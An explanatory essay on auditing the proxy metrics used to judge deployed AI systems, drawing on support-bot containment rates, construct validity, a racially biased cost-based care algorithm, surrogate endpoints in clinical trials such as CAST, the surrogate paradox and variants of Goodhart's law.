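# How to audit the metrics that are used to judge a deployed AI system

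## What a health proxy is, and why checking the system is not the same as checking the metric

An organisation that runs an AI system needs to know whether the system is doing its job. A lender wants to know whether its scoring model picks borrowers who will repay, and a shop whether its support assistant solves customers' problems. These results are hard to see from day to day, so operators watch quantities that their software already records, such as customer ratings, the share of tickets that close, scores from an automated judge, or an alarm that fires when the incoming data change. Whether operators should trust such a quantity is a separate question from how well the system scores on it.

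The *outcome* is the real-world result that the operator or the public cares about, such as a user's problem going away. A *health proxy* is a measurable quantity that an operator uses in place of the outcome to judge whether a deployed system is doing well. A number is a proxy only relative to some outcome, so someone has to name the outcome before anyone can audit the proxy. For example, a chat that needed no employee is close to the desired result itself for a finance department that wants a smaller wage bill, but for the customer it is at best a hint that the problem is gone.

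### Why operators use stand-ins

Some outcomes arrive late, as when a borrower defaults years after a model approved the loan. Others are so rare that a month of records contains too few to compare two versions of a system. Some cost too much to establish because an expert would have to read every case. Some are never known, as when a bank blocks a suspicious payment and does not find out whether it was fraudulent. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on how organisations monitor machine learning systems in use, and 15 of them report the lack of true answers as an obstacle.

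Customer support has most of these problems at once. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of them, or 5.55%. Of those ratings, 2,755 were the top score and 355 were a three or lower. The ratings are the only direct evidence available of what customers thought, but they are mostly favourable and come only from customers who chose to give them.

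Operators therefore tend to settle for a definition of success that their software can apply to every chat. *Autonomous Resolution*, a help page from Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, separates a "hard" resolution, where the customer confirms the issue is resolved, from a "soft" one, where the customer leaves without asking for more help. The soft version takes no effort to collect, but it counts customers who gave up together with those who were satisfied.

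### The usual proxies, layer by layer

Naveed and colleagues divide a deployed system into five layers, and operators have customary measures for each.

| Layer | What operators commonly watch | What can go wrong while it looks healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Availability, response time, error rate, load | The system delivers wrong answers quickly |
| Data | Completeness, freshness, shifts in the inputs | The inputs stay stable while the right answers change |
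| Model output | Shifts in predictions, automated scores for relevance or safety | The automated judge shares the model's mistakes |
| Agent behaviour | Task completion, valid tool calls, number of steps | The agent reaches a correct answer through an unsafe action |
| User and business results | Ratings, sales, resolution rate, repeat contact | Dissatisfied users leave without complaint |

Measures near the top of the table are easy to collect and available immediately, but only distantly related to what users care about. They also tend to be used more in practice. Operational performance and shifts in inputs or predictions are among the properties that the reviewed sources monitor most often, whereas only two sources monitor *concept drift*, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. Of the kinds of drift (change over time in a system's data, or in what the data imply),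 concept drift bears most directly on whether a model is still correct, but detecting it generally requires knowing some right answers. Eight sources cover four of the five layers, and none covers all five. Naveed and colleagues point out that inputs can shift without performance getting worse, and that a model can be wrong even when the distribution of its inputs is stable.

### Policy audit and proxy audit

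A *policy* here is anything that chooses actions and can be tuned to raise the proxy, such as a model, a rule for ranking search results, or a team that decides which version to launch. A *policy audit* takes the proxy as given and checks how the policy behaves and scores, while a *proxy audit* checks whether a better score on the proxy means a better outcome.

Most technical work that goes by the name of auditing is of the former kind. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, define the task as quantifying how well an agent would perform under its intended deployment conditions. The quantity they estimate is

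J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are numerical scores for the successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later scores less weight, and the sum runs over a fixed number of steps. The difficulty is that an auditor usually holds logs from an older system, which may never have entered the situations that the new one will meet, and more logs from the same old system cannot fill the gap. Li and colleagues therefore spend a limited budget of test runs on the situations that the new agent will often reach and the logs cover thinly, and they obtain more accurate estimates of J in simulations and on driving logs from Waymo vehicles. This is a real problem and a sensible solution. But the scores R enter the calculation from outside. Let R be 1 whenever a chat ends without a human and 0 otherwise, and a perfect audit yields a perfect estimate of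 how often chats end without a human. It contains no information about whether anyone got help.

Potteiger came much closer to a proxy audit. Many companies judge customer support by sentiment analysis, which classifies the tone of a customer's messages as positive, neutral or negative. A language model labelled the tone of each conversation and, from a separate prompt, estimated the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. Potteiger then compared both measures with the ratings customers had left. Tone correlated with the ratings at 0.36 and estimated satisfaction at 0.47. Customers had given a low rating in 29% of the conversations labelled negative and 51% of those with a low satisfaction estimate. Each measure found only about three in ten of the low ratings. The study comes from Dimension Labs, a company whose own platform produced the labels. The customer ratings are themselves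 a proxy, since they record opinions of the service and may differ from whether the problem was solved. The study also compares individual conversations rather than successive versions of an agent. Even so, it tests the metric itself, whereas checking that negative messages were counted correctly would not have revealed the 29% figure.

### A worked example: containment

Suppose a company runs an AI support assistant and judges it by *containment*, the share of chats that end without an employee stepping in. The company's goal is to solve customers' problems. A new version of the assistant raises containment from 70% to 78%. Before launch, an auditor recounts the chats, confirms that the company assigned customers to the two versions at random, and checks that no employee stepped into a chat marked as contained. The auditor finds no errors, and the 78% figure is correct.

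Someone then follows up a random sample of contained chats and finds that the problem was solved in 80% of them under the old version and 68% under the new one. The share of all chats solved without a human is C × q, where C is the containment rate and q is the share of contained chats that end in a solution. That share fell from 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% to 0.78 × 0.68 = 53%.

| Per 1,000 chats | Old version | New version |
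|---|---|---|
| End without a human | 700 | 780 |
| … and the problem is solved | 560 | 530 |
| … and the problem is not solved | 140 | 250 |
| Go to a human | 300 | 220 |

The policy audit correctly measured how many chats the assistant contains, but the company had assumed that this also showed how many customers it helps. The new version could match the old one only if q stayed at or above 0.56 ÷ 0.78, or about 72%.

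The loss is larger than three points when the chats that reach staff are counted. If staff solve the same share h of the chats they receive under both versions, then out of 1,000 customers, 560 + 300h leave with a solution under the old version and 530 + 220h under the new one. The new version is worse for every value of h. At h = 0.9, the totals are 830 and 728. The dashboard shows an improvement of eight points, but the share of problems solved falls by about ten points because the assistant now keeps customers whom an employee would have helped.

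A rise in containment can still be good news. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that T-Tech deployed for questions about its referral programme. In an eight-day randomised test with about 17,500 conversations on each side, the share closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% under the old bot to 80.8%. This was a bigger jump than in the invented case, and containment alone would not show that the two cases differ. The team tracked repeat contact separately because closing a chat does not necessarily resolve the customer's problem. The share of repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions that they read, against 25.9% for the old bot's. Neither check measures the outcome itself, and a customer who gives up for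 good also makes no repeat contact. But if the agent had gained its 17.5 points mainly by leaving customers without help, we would expect at least one of these figures to have worsened.

Sometimes the count itself is wrong. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to ITPro, the staff union disputed that calls were falling. The bank reversed the cuts in August and, according to Information Age, admitted that it had been wrong to declare the roles redundant. Because the fall in calls was disputed, a recount was the right place to start, whereas in the containment example a recount would find no error.

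### From dashboard to training signal

How robust a proxy must be depends on how people use it. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, selection or incentives push up a proxy's value, and it increases across three common uses.

A dashboard puts the least pressure on a proxy. Staff check containment each week and investigate when it drops, but they don't change the system just to raise it. The pressure grows when a team uses the proxy to decide what to launch. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports online tests in which new support agents achieved higher customer satisfaction and self-service than an older system. A team that runs many such tests and keeps the winners is selecting for whatever raises those measures. Training applies the most pressure, because an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the score.

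The T-Tech project contains all three uses, with different measures for each. During training, the agent earned reward mainly for making claims that its retrieved evidence supported and for covering the verified claims in past operators' replies. The team used automation, operator time and expert-reviewed errors to guide its choice of a version to launch, and monitored the system for about five weeks after the final test. One trained variant also earned reward for matching templates of operators' answers. An automated judge, which the team had calibrated against human annotations, chose this variant in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. With live customers, however, the variant closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, while the version it was compared with closed 84.4%. Stoianov and colleagues conclude that calibrating a judge to human preferences does not replace checking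 the proxy against live results. The templates may not explain the gap, because the variant also made unsupported or rule-breaking statements far more often in offline tests (23.5% of its text answers against 8.6%). The conclusion still holds, because the judge favored the version that closed fewer live conversations without a human, whatever the cause.

A seller can also have a financial incentive to define success loosely. Intercom's staff, replying to a complaint by the customer bosbeest in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, wrote that the company bills a conversation as a resolution when the user gets an answer and does not ask for further help. Intercom is therefore paid for each conversation that meets this loose definition.

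In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audit in British universities. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators. He argued that the more heavily an indicator weighs in decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In his example of school achievement tests, teaching to the test makes the teaching worse as well as the scores less informative. Goodhart and Campbell both described a tendency, which several mechanisms can produce. A proxy's good record as a dashboard figure therefore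 does not carry over to its use as a launch criterion or a training reward. For example, containment may have been a fair guide to solved problems until the company began using it to choose versions.

### How often anyone checks

There is little published evidence that monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are grey literature, largely the websites of monitoring tools. Seventy-eight of the 94 present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The tools without a published evaluation may still work, and vendors may have tested them privately, but buyers have little evidence to rely on, particularly for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 relevant sources are tool websites. The existing evaluations mostly concern technical performance,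 such as accuracy and speed, and seldom the effect on users or on the business.

The review recommends combining proxy monitoring with direct evaluation of a sample. Operators should take some cases that the monitor flagged and some that it did not, and link them to delayed labels, expert review, user feedback or incident records as these become available. They can then estimate when the proxy is reliable, learn which failures it misses, and recalibrate it as the system changes. Flagged cases can reveal false alarms, but operators need the unflagged ones to find missed failures. In the containment example, the contained chats are the unflagged cases, and the fall from 80% to 68% occurred among them. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* gives compatible advice for call centres, which is to survey callers specifically about resolution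 because it differs from satisfaction.

Where no feedback exists, Naveed and colleagues compare several metrics with one another. This is a much weaker check, because the metrics can agree and all be wrong. Potteiger quotes a customer who wrote "I gave up" and left the lowest rating after a conversation whose tone the model had labelled neutral. Without the rating, the neutral tone and the lack of a further request would both have suggested that the conversation had gone well.

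## What it means for a metric to track an outcome

Saying that a metric "tracks" an outcome can mean three things. The *measurement claim* is that the metric measures what the operator cares about. The *prediction claim* is that cases that score better on the metric tend to have better outcomes. The *causal claim* is that a change that improves the metric will also improve the outcome. Operators often have evidence for one of these claims but act on another.

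The number of fire engines at a fire predicts the damage fairly well, because big fires draw more engines. But it does not measure damage, and sending fewer engines would increase the damage. An insurer who wants an early estimate of claims only needs the number to predict damage. A company that launches whichever version of its assistant has the higher containment needs to know that changes that raise containment also improve the outcome. This causal claim is the hardest to support.

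### Does the metric measure the right thing?

Social scientists have long dealt with quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They call such a quantity a *construct* and infer it from things they can observe, like a person's income. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the measurements capture the construct. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to computing. They argue that many harms of unfair algorithms begin as a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it. A solved support problem is also partly a construct, since someone has to decide whether a workaround counts as a solution.

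Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe seven aspects of it. Four of these matter most for a proxy audit.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. Income omits wealth, so it is a poor measure of socioeconomic status for an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Containment has both faults as a measure of solved problems, because it includes customers who gave up and leaves out those whom staff helped.

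*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's contribution from changes in pupils' test results. One such model gave a low score to Sarah Wysocki, whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents thought highly of her. The other measures must themselves be valid. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that treats arrests as crimes, but that agreement would prove very little.

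A measure has *discriminant validity* if it correlates with other constructs only as much as the construct it is meant to measure is related to them. If an automated judge gave longer answers higher helpfulness scores, even among answers that experts found equally helpful, its scores would partly measure length.

*Predictive validity* is a measure's ability to predict related facts that did not go into it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from the usual test in machine learning, which checks whether a model predicts its own target on new cases. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies these ideas to AI agents and describes the form of predictive validity that matters most to an operator, which is whether an evaluation score predicts performance in deployment.

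All of this requires *reliability*, meaning that a measure gives similar results when the construct stays the same. A New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a value-added model one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

Developers of AI evaluations often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of them either used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or didn't define it, and that slightly fewer than half gave no argument or evidence for their validity.

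In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran convergent and discriminant checks on 56 benchmarks, using scores from 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They excluded eight benchmarks on which scores had bunched together or answer formats had distorted the results, then compared how the other 48 rank the models. If the benchmarks measure what they are meant to, two bias benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and a bias benchmark should agree less well with a reasoning benchmark.

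Often neither held. Among benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs showed almost no correlation or a negative one. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated across the two groups about as well as within each group, so the groups may not be measuring separate things. The clearest case is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One item mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

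The format of the test mattered too. In a regression predicting agreement between benchmarks, sharing a scoring format had a larger coefficient than sharing a concept (0.28 against 0.14). When format was reduced to whether or not a language model graded the benchmark, its effect rose to 0.53 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. This is a concern for any dashboard that shows helpfulness, accuracy and tone as separate scores from one automated judge, because the scores may move together as a result of sharing that judge.

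Safety may consist of several distinct things. If so, weak correlations between safety benchmarks do not mean that any of the benchmarks is bad, and Desai and colleagues do not claim that they do. Their analysis also contains no outcomes from deployment. It bears on the measurement claim but does not settle the other two.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can predict well, pass an ordinary audit and still measure the wrong thing, as a study of American hospital care shows. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to primary care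 patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers also had the algorithm's inputs, its training target and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of this score for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The programme was meant for people with the greatest need for care, and cost was the proxy for need.

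Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score. To see how this gap affected access, the researchers simulated a selection without it, replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

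The explanation is that patients don't always receive the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poverty, transport, work and distrust of the health system can keep a sick person from seeing a doctor. The algorithm correctly predicted that Black patients would cost less, and the programme treated them as healthier.

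A policy audit with cost as the given target would have passed this algorithm, and a check for racial bias in the cost predictions would have found almost none. The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Improving the predictions would not have fixed the problem, because a more accurate forecast of cost reproduces the gap in spending more faithfully. An auditor can see the problem only by comparing the score with health, which requires health records that the cost target does not contain.

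Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table shows the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
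| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding the patients the other labels would have selected, and one could defend any of the labels as a sign of who would benefit. Yet the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

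Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Human review of a system's recommendations is therefore a weak safeguard against a bad proxy, at least where the proxy determines which cases the human sees.

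Tests of construct validity would have revealed the problem earlier. Jacobs and Wallach find that the metric fails several of them. Cost reflects access to care as well as health, which is a problem of content validity. Only 18% of the selected patients were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average, so the scores correlated with race in the wrong direction. Equal scores also did not predict equal health.

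The study has gaps of its own. Its count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often will have fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate how sick the Black patients were. The study also adopted, without testing it, the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. If that assumption is wrong, the programme would select the wrong people even with a perfect measure of need.

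### Why a correlation across users is not enough

Cost and health were at least related. For many product metrics, the sole evidence is that users with more of X also have more of Y, which supports only the claim that X predicts Y.

Suppose a news app uses daily clicks as a proxy for user retention. Half the users are light users, who click on 2 articles a day, and 40% of them are still using the app after six months. The other half are heavy users, who click on 10 articles a day, and 80% of them stay. Across users, each additional daily click is associated with retention that is five percentage points higher. An analyst might conclude that a redesign that adds two clicks a day will raise retention by ten points.

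But heavy users may both click more and stay because they are more interested in news. In that case, if the redesign adds two clicks a day through sensational headlines and leaves people's interest unchanged, retention will stay at 60%. Suppose the headlines also irritate people and lower retention by three points in each group. Light users now click on 4 articles and 37% of them stay, while heavy users click on 12 and 77% stay. Retention across the app has fallen from 60% to 57%. Yet among users of the new version, each additional click still goes with five more points of retention, so an analyst who rechecks the correlation after the launch will find it as strong as before.

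This has happened in medicine. In a trial with 1,233 patients with severe kidney disease, doctors compared a standard and a high dose of a drug that raises *hematocrit*, the share of blood made up of red cells. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that patients with a higher hematocrit died less often in both groups. In the pooled data, a hematocrit ten points higher was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, at least partly because the drug promotes blood clots.

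*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar discrepancy in breast cancer. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and the surgeon sometimes finds no tumour left. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those without remaining tumour had less than half the rate of later relapse or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on tumour clearance accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death, with a confidence interval from 0 to 25%. Twelve trials of quite different treatments are not many, and the interval leaves room for a modest relation. The strong correlation between patients doesn't show that a drug that clears more tumours will prevent more relapses, because patients with milder cancer tend to do well on both measures whatever the drug does.

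*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives an everyday example. Students who sit at the front of a class tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest students to the front should not expect their grades to improve.

A weak correlation can also mislead, because a score that is of little use for finding unhappy customers may still be good for comparing versions of an agent. Potteiger's satisfaction estimates, for example, correlated only moderately with customers' ratings, but that alone is not a reason to reject them for judging an agent. Suppose an automated score equals true satisfaction plus random error, and the error's standard deviation is three times that of satisfaction. The correlation across conversations is then only 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32. But the errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of conversations, so if a new version raises true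 satisfaction, the average score rises by nearly the same amount. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the change, which a correlation from a single version cannot show.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have worked on the causal claim for decades, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. They call a proxy that replaces the outcome in a trial a *surrogate*. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. A surrogate is valid for a given treatment and outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

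Two premises do most of the work in meeting this criterion. One is that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The other is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment, so that once we know a person's surrogate value, it makes no difference to our forecast of the outcome which treatment the person had. In symbols,

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment.

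The consequence is easiest to see when S is a yes-or-no variable. Let p₁ be the chance of a good outcome for people with S = 1 and p₀ the chance for people with S = 0. By the second premise these chances are the same with and without the treatment, so the treatment can change the outcome only by moving people from one value of S to the other:

effect on T = (p₁ − p₀) × effect on S.

Suppose that 80% of the users who finish an app's tutorial stay for a year, compared with 50% of the others, and that a new version raises the share who finish from 40% to 60%. The formula gives a gain of 0.3 × 0.2, or six points, which would raise retention from 62% to 68%. But suppose the new version raised the share by letting people click through the tutorial without reading it, and only 65% of those who finish now stay. Retention is then 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 59%, a fall of three points. The first premise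 still holds, because finishing the tutorial still predicts staying. The second fails because users who finish have become less likely to stay, just as contained chats became less likely to end in a solution in the containment example.

Fleming and Powers call this second premise very restrictive. Arguing for it in advance requires knowing the main ways the disease harms the patient, how fully the surrogate captures the treatment's effect on these, and what else the treatment does. Researchers rarely know this much about a disease, and product teams probably don't know this much about their users.

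The premise is also hard to check from data. The check requires outcomes for people who had the treatment, and once those are available, nobody needs the surrogate to judge that treatment. The point of validating a surrogate is to use it for the next treatment, which requires the further assumption that the premise will hold there too. Selection is another problem, because the people who finish the tutorial under the new version differ from those who finished it under the old one. If the extra finishers are less keen on the app, retention among finishers will drop even if the tutorial helps each of them as much as before. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that Prentice's criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that comparing people who happen to have the same surrogate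 value is not the same as fixing that value by experiment. The criterion can therefore fail on the data when there is no harm, or hold because a harm and a selection effect cancel out.

People's reactions to a surrogate can also weaken its link to the outcome. Doctors may treat patients who still have a tumour after surgery more aggressively, as Buyse and colleagues point out, so a drug that clears fewer tumours may lead to the same survival as one that clears more. A company that telephones every customer who leaves a low rating can similarly weaken the link between its ratings and the outcome. For such reasons, medical statisticians now mostly compare effects on the surrogate with effects on the outcome across many past trials. Operators can apply this method to their own experiments.

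Even a good surrogate is good only for a particular outcome. Fleming and Powers describe a review of blood pressure drug trials with some 500,000 patients. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, its effect on heart attacks less well, and its effect on heart failure poorly.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns people who have survived a heart attack. Many of them have frequent extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would also prevent deaths. According to Fleming and Powers, doctors were giving them to more than a quarter of a million Americans each year before anyone had finished a large trial with deaths as the outcome.

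The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was that trial. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. By the end of March 1989, they had randomised 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited. So the proxy had already improved under treatment in every patient who entered the comparison. The investigators then stopped encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. The final totals reported by Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

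| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs did suppress extra heartbeats, which is what a policy audit would have checked.

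We cannot learn from CAST whether the extra beats are themselves dangerous. They may be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do little good even with a harmless drug. Because the trial was randomised, we do know that the drugs killed people in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture. Evidence that a proxy fails, like evidence that it works, has to be transportable to the setting where it is used. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, objects that doctors have applied the CAST result to many other heart conditions, although the trial enrolled only patients between six days and two years after a heart attack.

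### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the *surrogate paradox*. A change improves the proxy, the proxy is good for the outcome, and the change still harms the outcome. Researchers define "good for" in two ways. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, which uses the heart drugs as its example, requires only that the proxy and outcome be positively associated. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) requires that the proxy have a positive average causal effect on the outcome, and gives conditions for excluding the paradox that researchers can check on observed data.

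The American epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways in which the paradox can arise: a direct harm, confounding, and effects that fall on different people. A small model covers direct harm and confounding. Let A be 1 for users who get the change and 0 for the others, and let U be some trait of the user, such as interest in the product, which affects both the proxy S and the outcome T:

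S = αA + λU

T = βS + δA + γU

If the operator assigns A at random, the measured effect of the change on the proxy is α and its effect on the outcome is αβ + δ. The term αβ is the part of the effect on the outcome that runs through the proxy, and δ is the rest.

**Direct harm.** The outcome gets worse if δ is negative and larger in magnitude than αβ. With α = 1, β = 2 and δ = −3, the proxy rises by 1 and the outcome falls by 1, even though each unit of the proxy adds 2 to the outcome. Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, seems to have worked like this. It raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol more than existing treatment did, but it also raised blood pressure, and investigators stopped the trial early because of deaths. Statins, an earlier class of drugs, had given people confidence in cholesterol as a surrogate. Fleming and Powers conclude that a surrogate's record with one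 class of drugs does not carry over to another class with different side effects. An operator can make the same mistake by trusting containment after someone makes the button for reaching an employee harder to find, because containment rose together with solved problems whenever engineers improved the assistant's answers.

**Confounding.** The proxy looks beneficial because U drives both it and the outcome. Suppose the proxy is the number of messages a user sends to an assistant, and U is the user's interest. One more unit of interest leads a user to send one more message (λ = 1) and adds 3 to satisfaction (γ = 3), while each additional message is a small nuisance that subtracts 1 (β = −1). Across users, one more message therefore goes with 2 more units of satisfaction. Now a new version asks an unnecessary question in each conversation, so everybody sends one more message. Satisfaction falls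 by 1, because interest has not changed. An ordinary randomised test does not remove this error, because it randomises the version and not the number of messages. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* makes the same point about clinical trials, where the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are safe from confounding but the relation between surrogate and outcome is not. This case is no paradox on the causal reading of "good for", since more messages are in fact bad for users, but an operator who has only the correlation cannot know that they are.

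**Effects that fall on different people.** The model uses the same α and β for everyone. But a change may raise the proxy for some users and lower it for others, and a unit of the proxy may be worth more to some than to others. Suppose the proxy is the number of requests an assistant completes, and a new version is faster with simple requests but worse with complicated ones. For each of 60 users with simple requests, the proxy rises by 1 and a unit is worth 1. For each of 40 users with complicated requests, the proxy falls by 1 and a unit is worth 3.

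| Users | Number | Change in proxy, each | Worth of one unit | Change in proxy, total | Change in outcome, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 60 | +1 | 1 | +60 | +60 |
| Complicated requests | 40 | −1 | 3 | −40 | −120 |
| All | 100 | +0.2 on average | 1.8 on average | +20 | −60 |

The proxy total rises by 20 and the outcome total falls by 60. There is no hidden side effect in this example and no confounding, and a completed request is good for every single user. The error comes from multiplying averages. An analyst who knows that the proxy rose by 0.2 per user, and that a unit is worth 1.8 on average, would forecast a gain of 0.36 per user, or 36 in total. But the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If a is a user's change in the proxy and b is the worth of a unit to that user, then

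average of a × b = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b,

which here is 0.36 − 0.96 = −0.60 per user. The covariance is negative because the users who lose are those to whom a unit matters most. If a unit is worth w to users with complicated requests, the outcome total changes by 60 − 40w, which is negative as soon as w exceeds 1.5.

The calculation also shows that this cannot happen if the proxy falls for nobody, because there are then no losses to outweigh the gains. Nor can it happen if a unit of the proxy is worth the same to everyone, because the totals for the proxy and the outcome then have the same sign. Equal worth is a strong assumption, however. It failed for the care-management algorithm, where a dollar of medical spending stood for more illness in a Black patient than in a White one.

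An operator who suspects such a pattern can break down the results of an experiment by type of request, and in this example would see +60 and −40 instead of +20. This works only if the operator records the characteristic that separates the groups, and the operator still needs a sample of actual outcomes to estimate what a unit of the proxy is worth in each group. The breakdown also can't show the effect on each individual, because each user gets either the old version or the new one. A group whose average rises may include people for whom the new version lowered the proxy.

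## How a metric fails once decisions depend on it

A change can raise a proxy and accidentally harm the outcome. This happens more often once an organisation chooses changes because they raise the proxy, whether or not they help anyone. Goodhart and Campbell described this tendency but did not distinguish the ways it comes about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In its model, a decision-maker wants a high value of a goal G, sees only a metric M, and accepts every option whose M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold makes the selection stronger.

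### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Regressional* failure occurs whenever the metric is inexact. An option can score well because its G is high or because the error in M raises its score, so the options above the threshold tend to have both. For example, the care-management algorithm chose patients by predicted cost, which meant selecting partly for access to care. Manheim and Garrabrant treat an overlooked cause of this kind as extra noise in the metric. An auditor can detect regressional failure by measuring outcomes among the selected cases. These outcomes will be worse than the scores implied, though usually still better than those among the rest.

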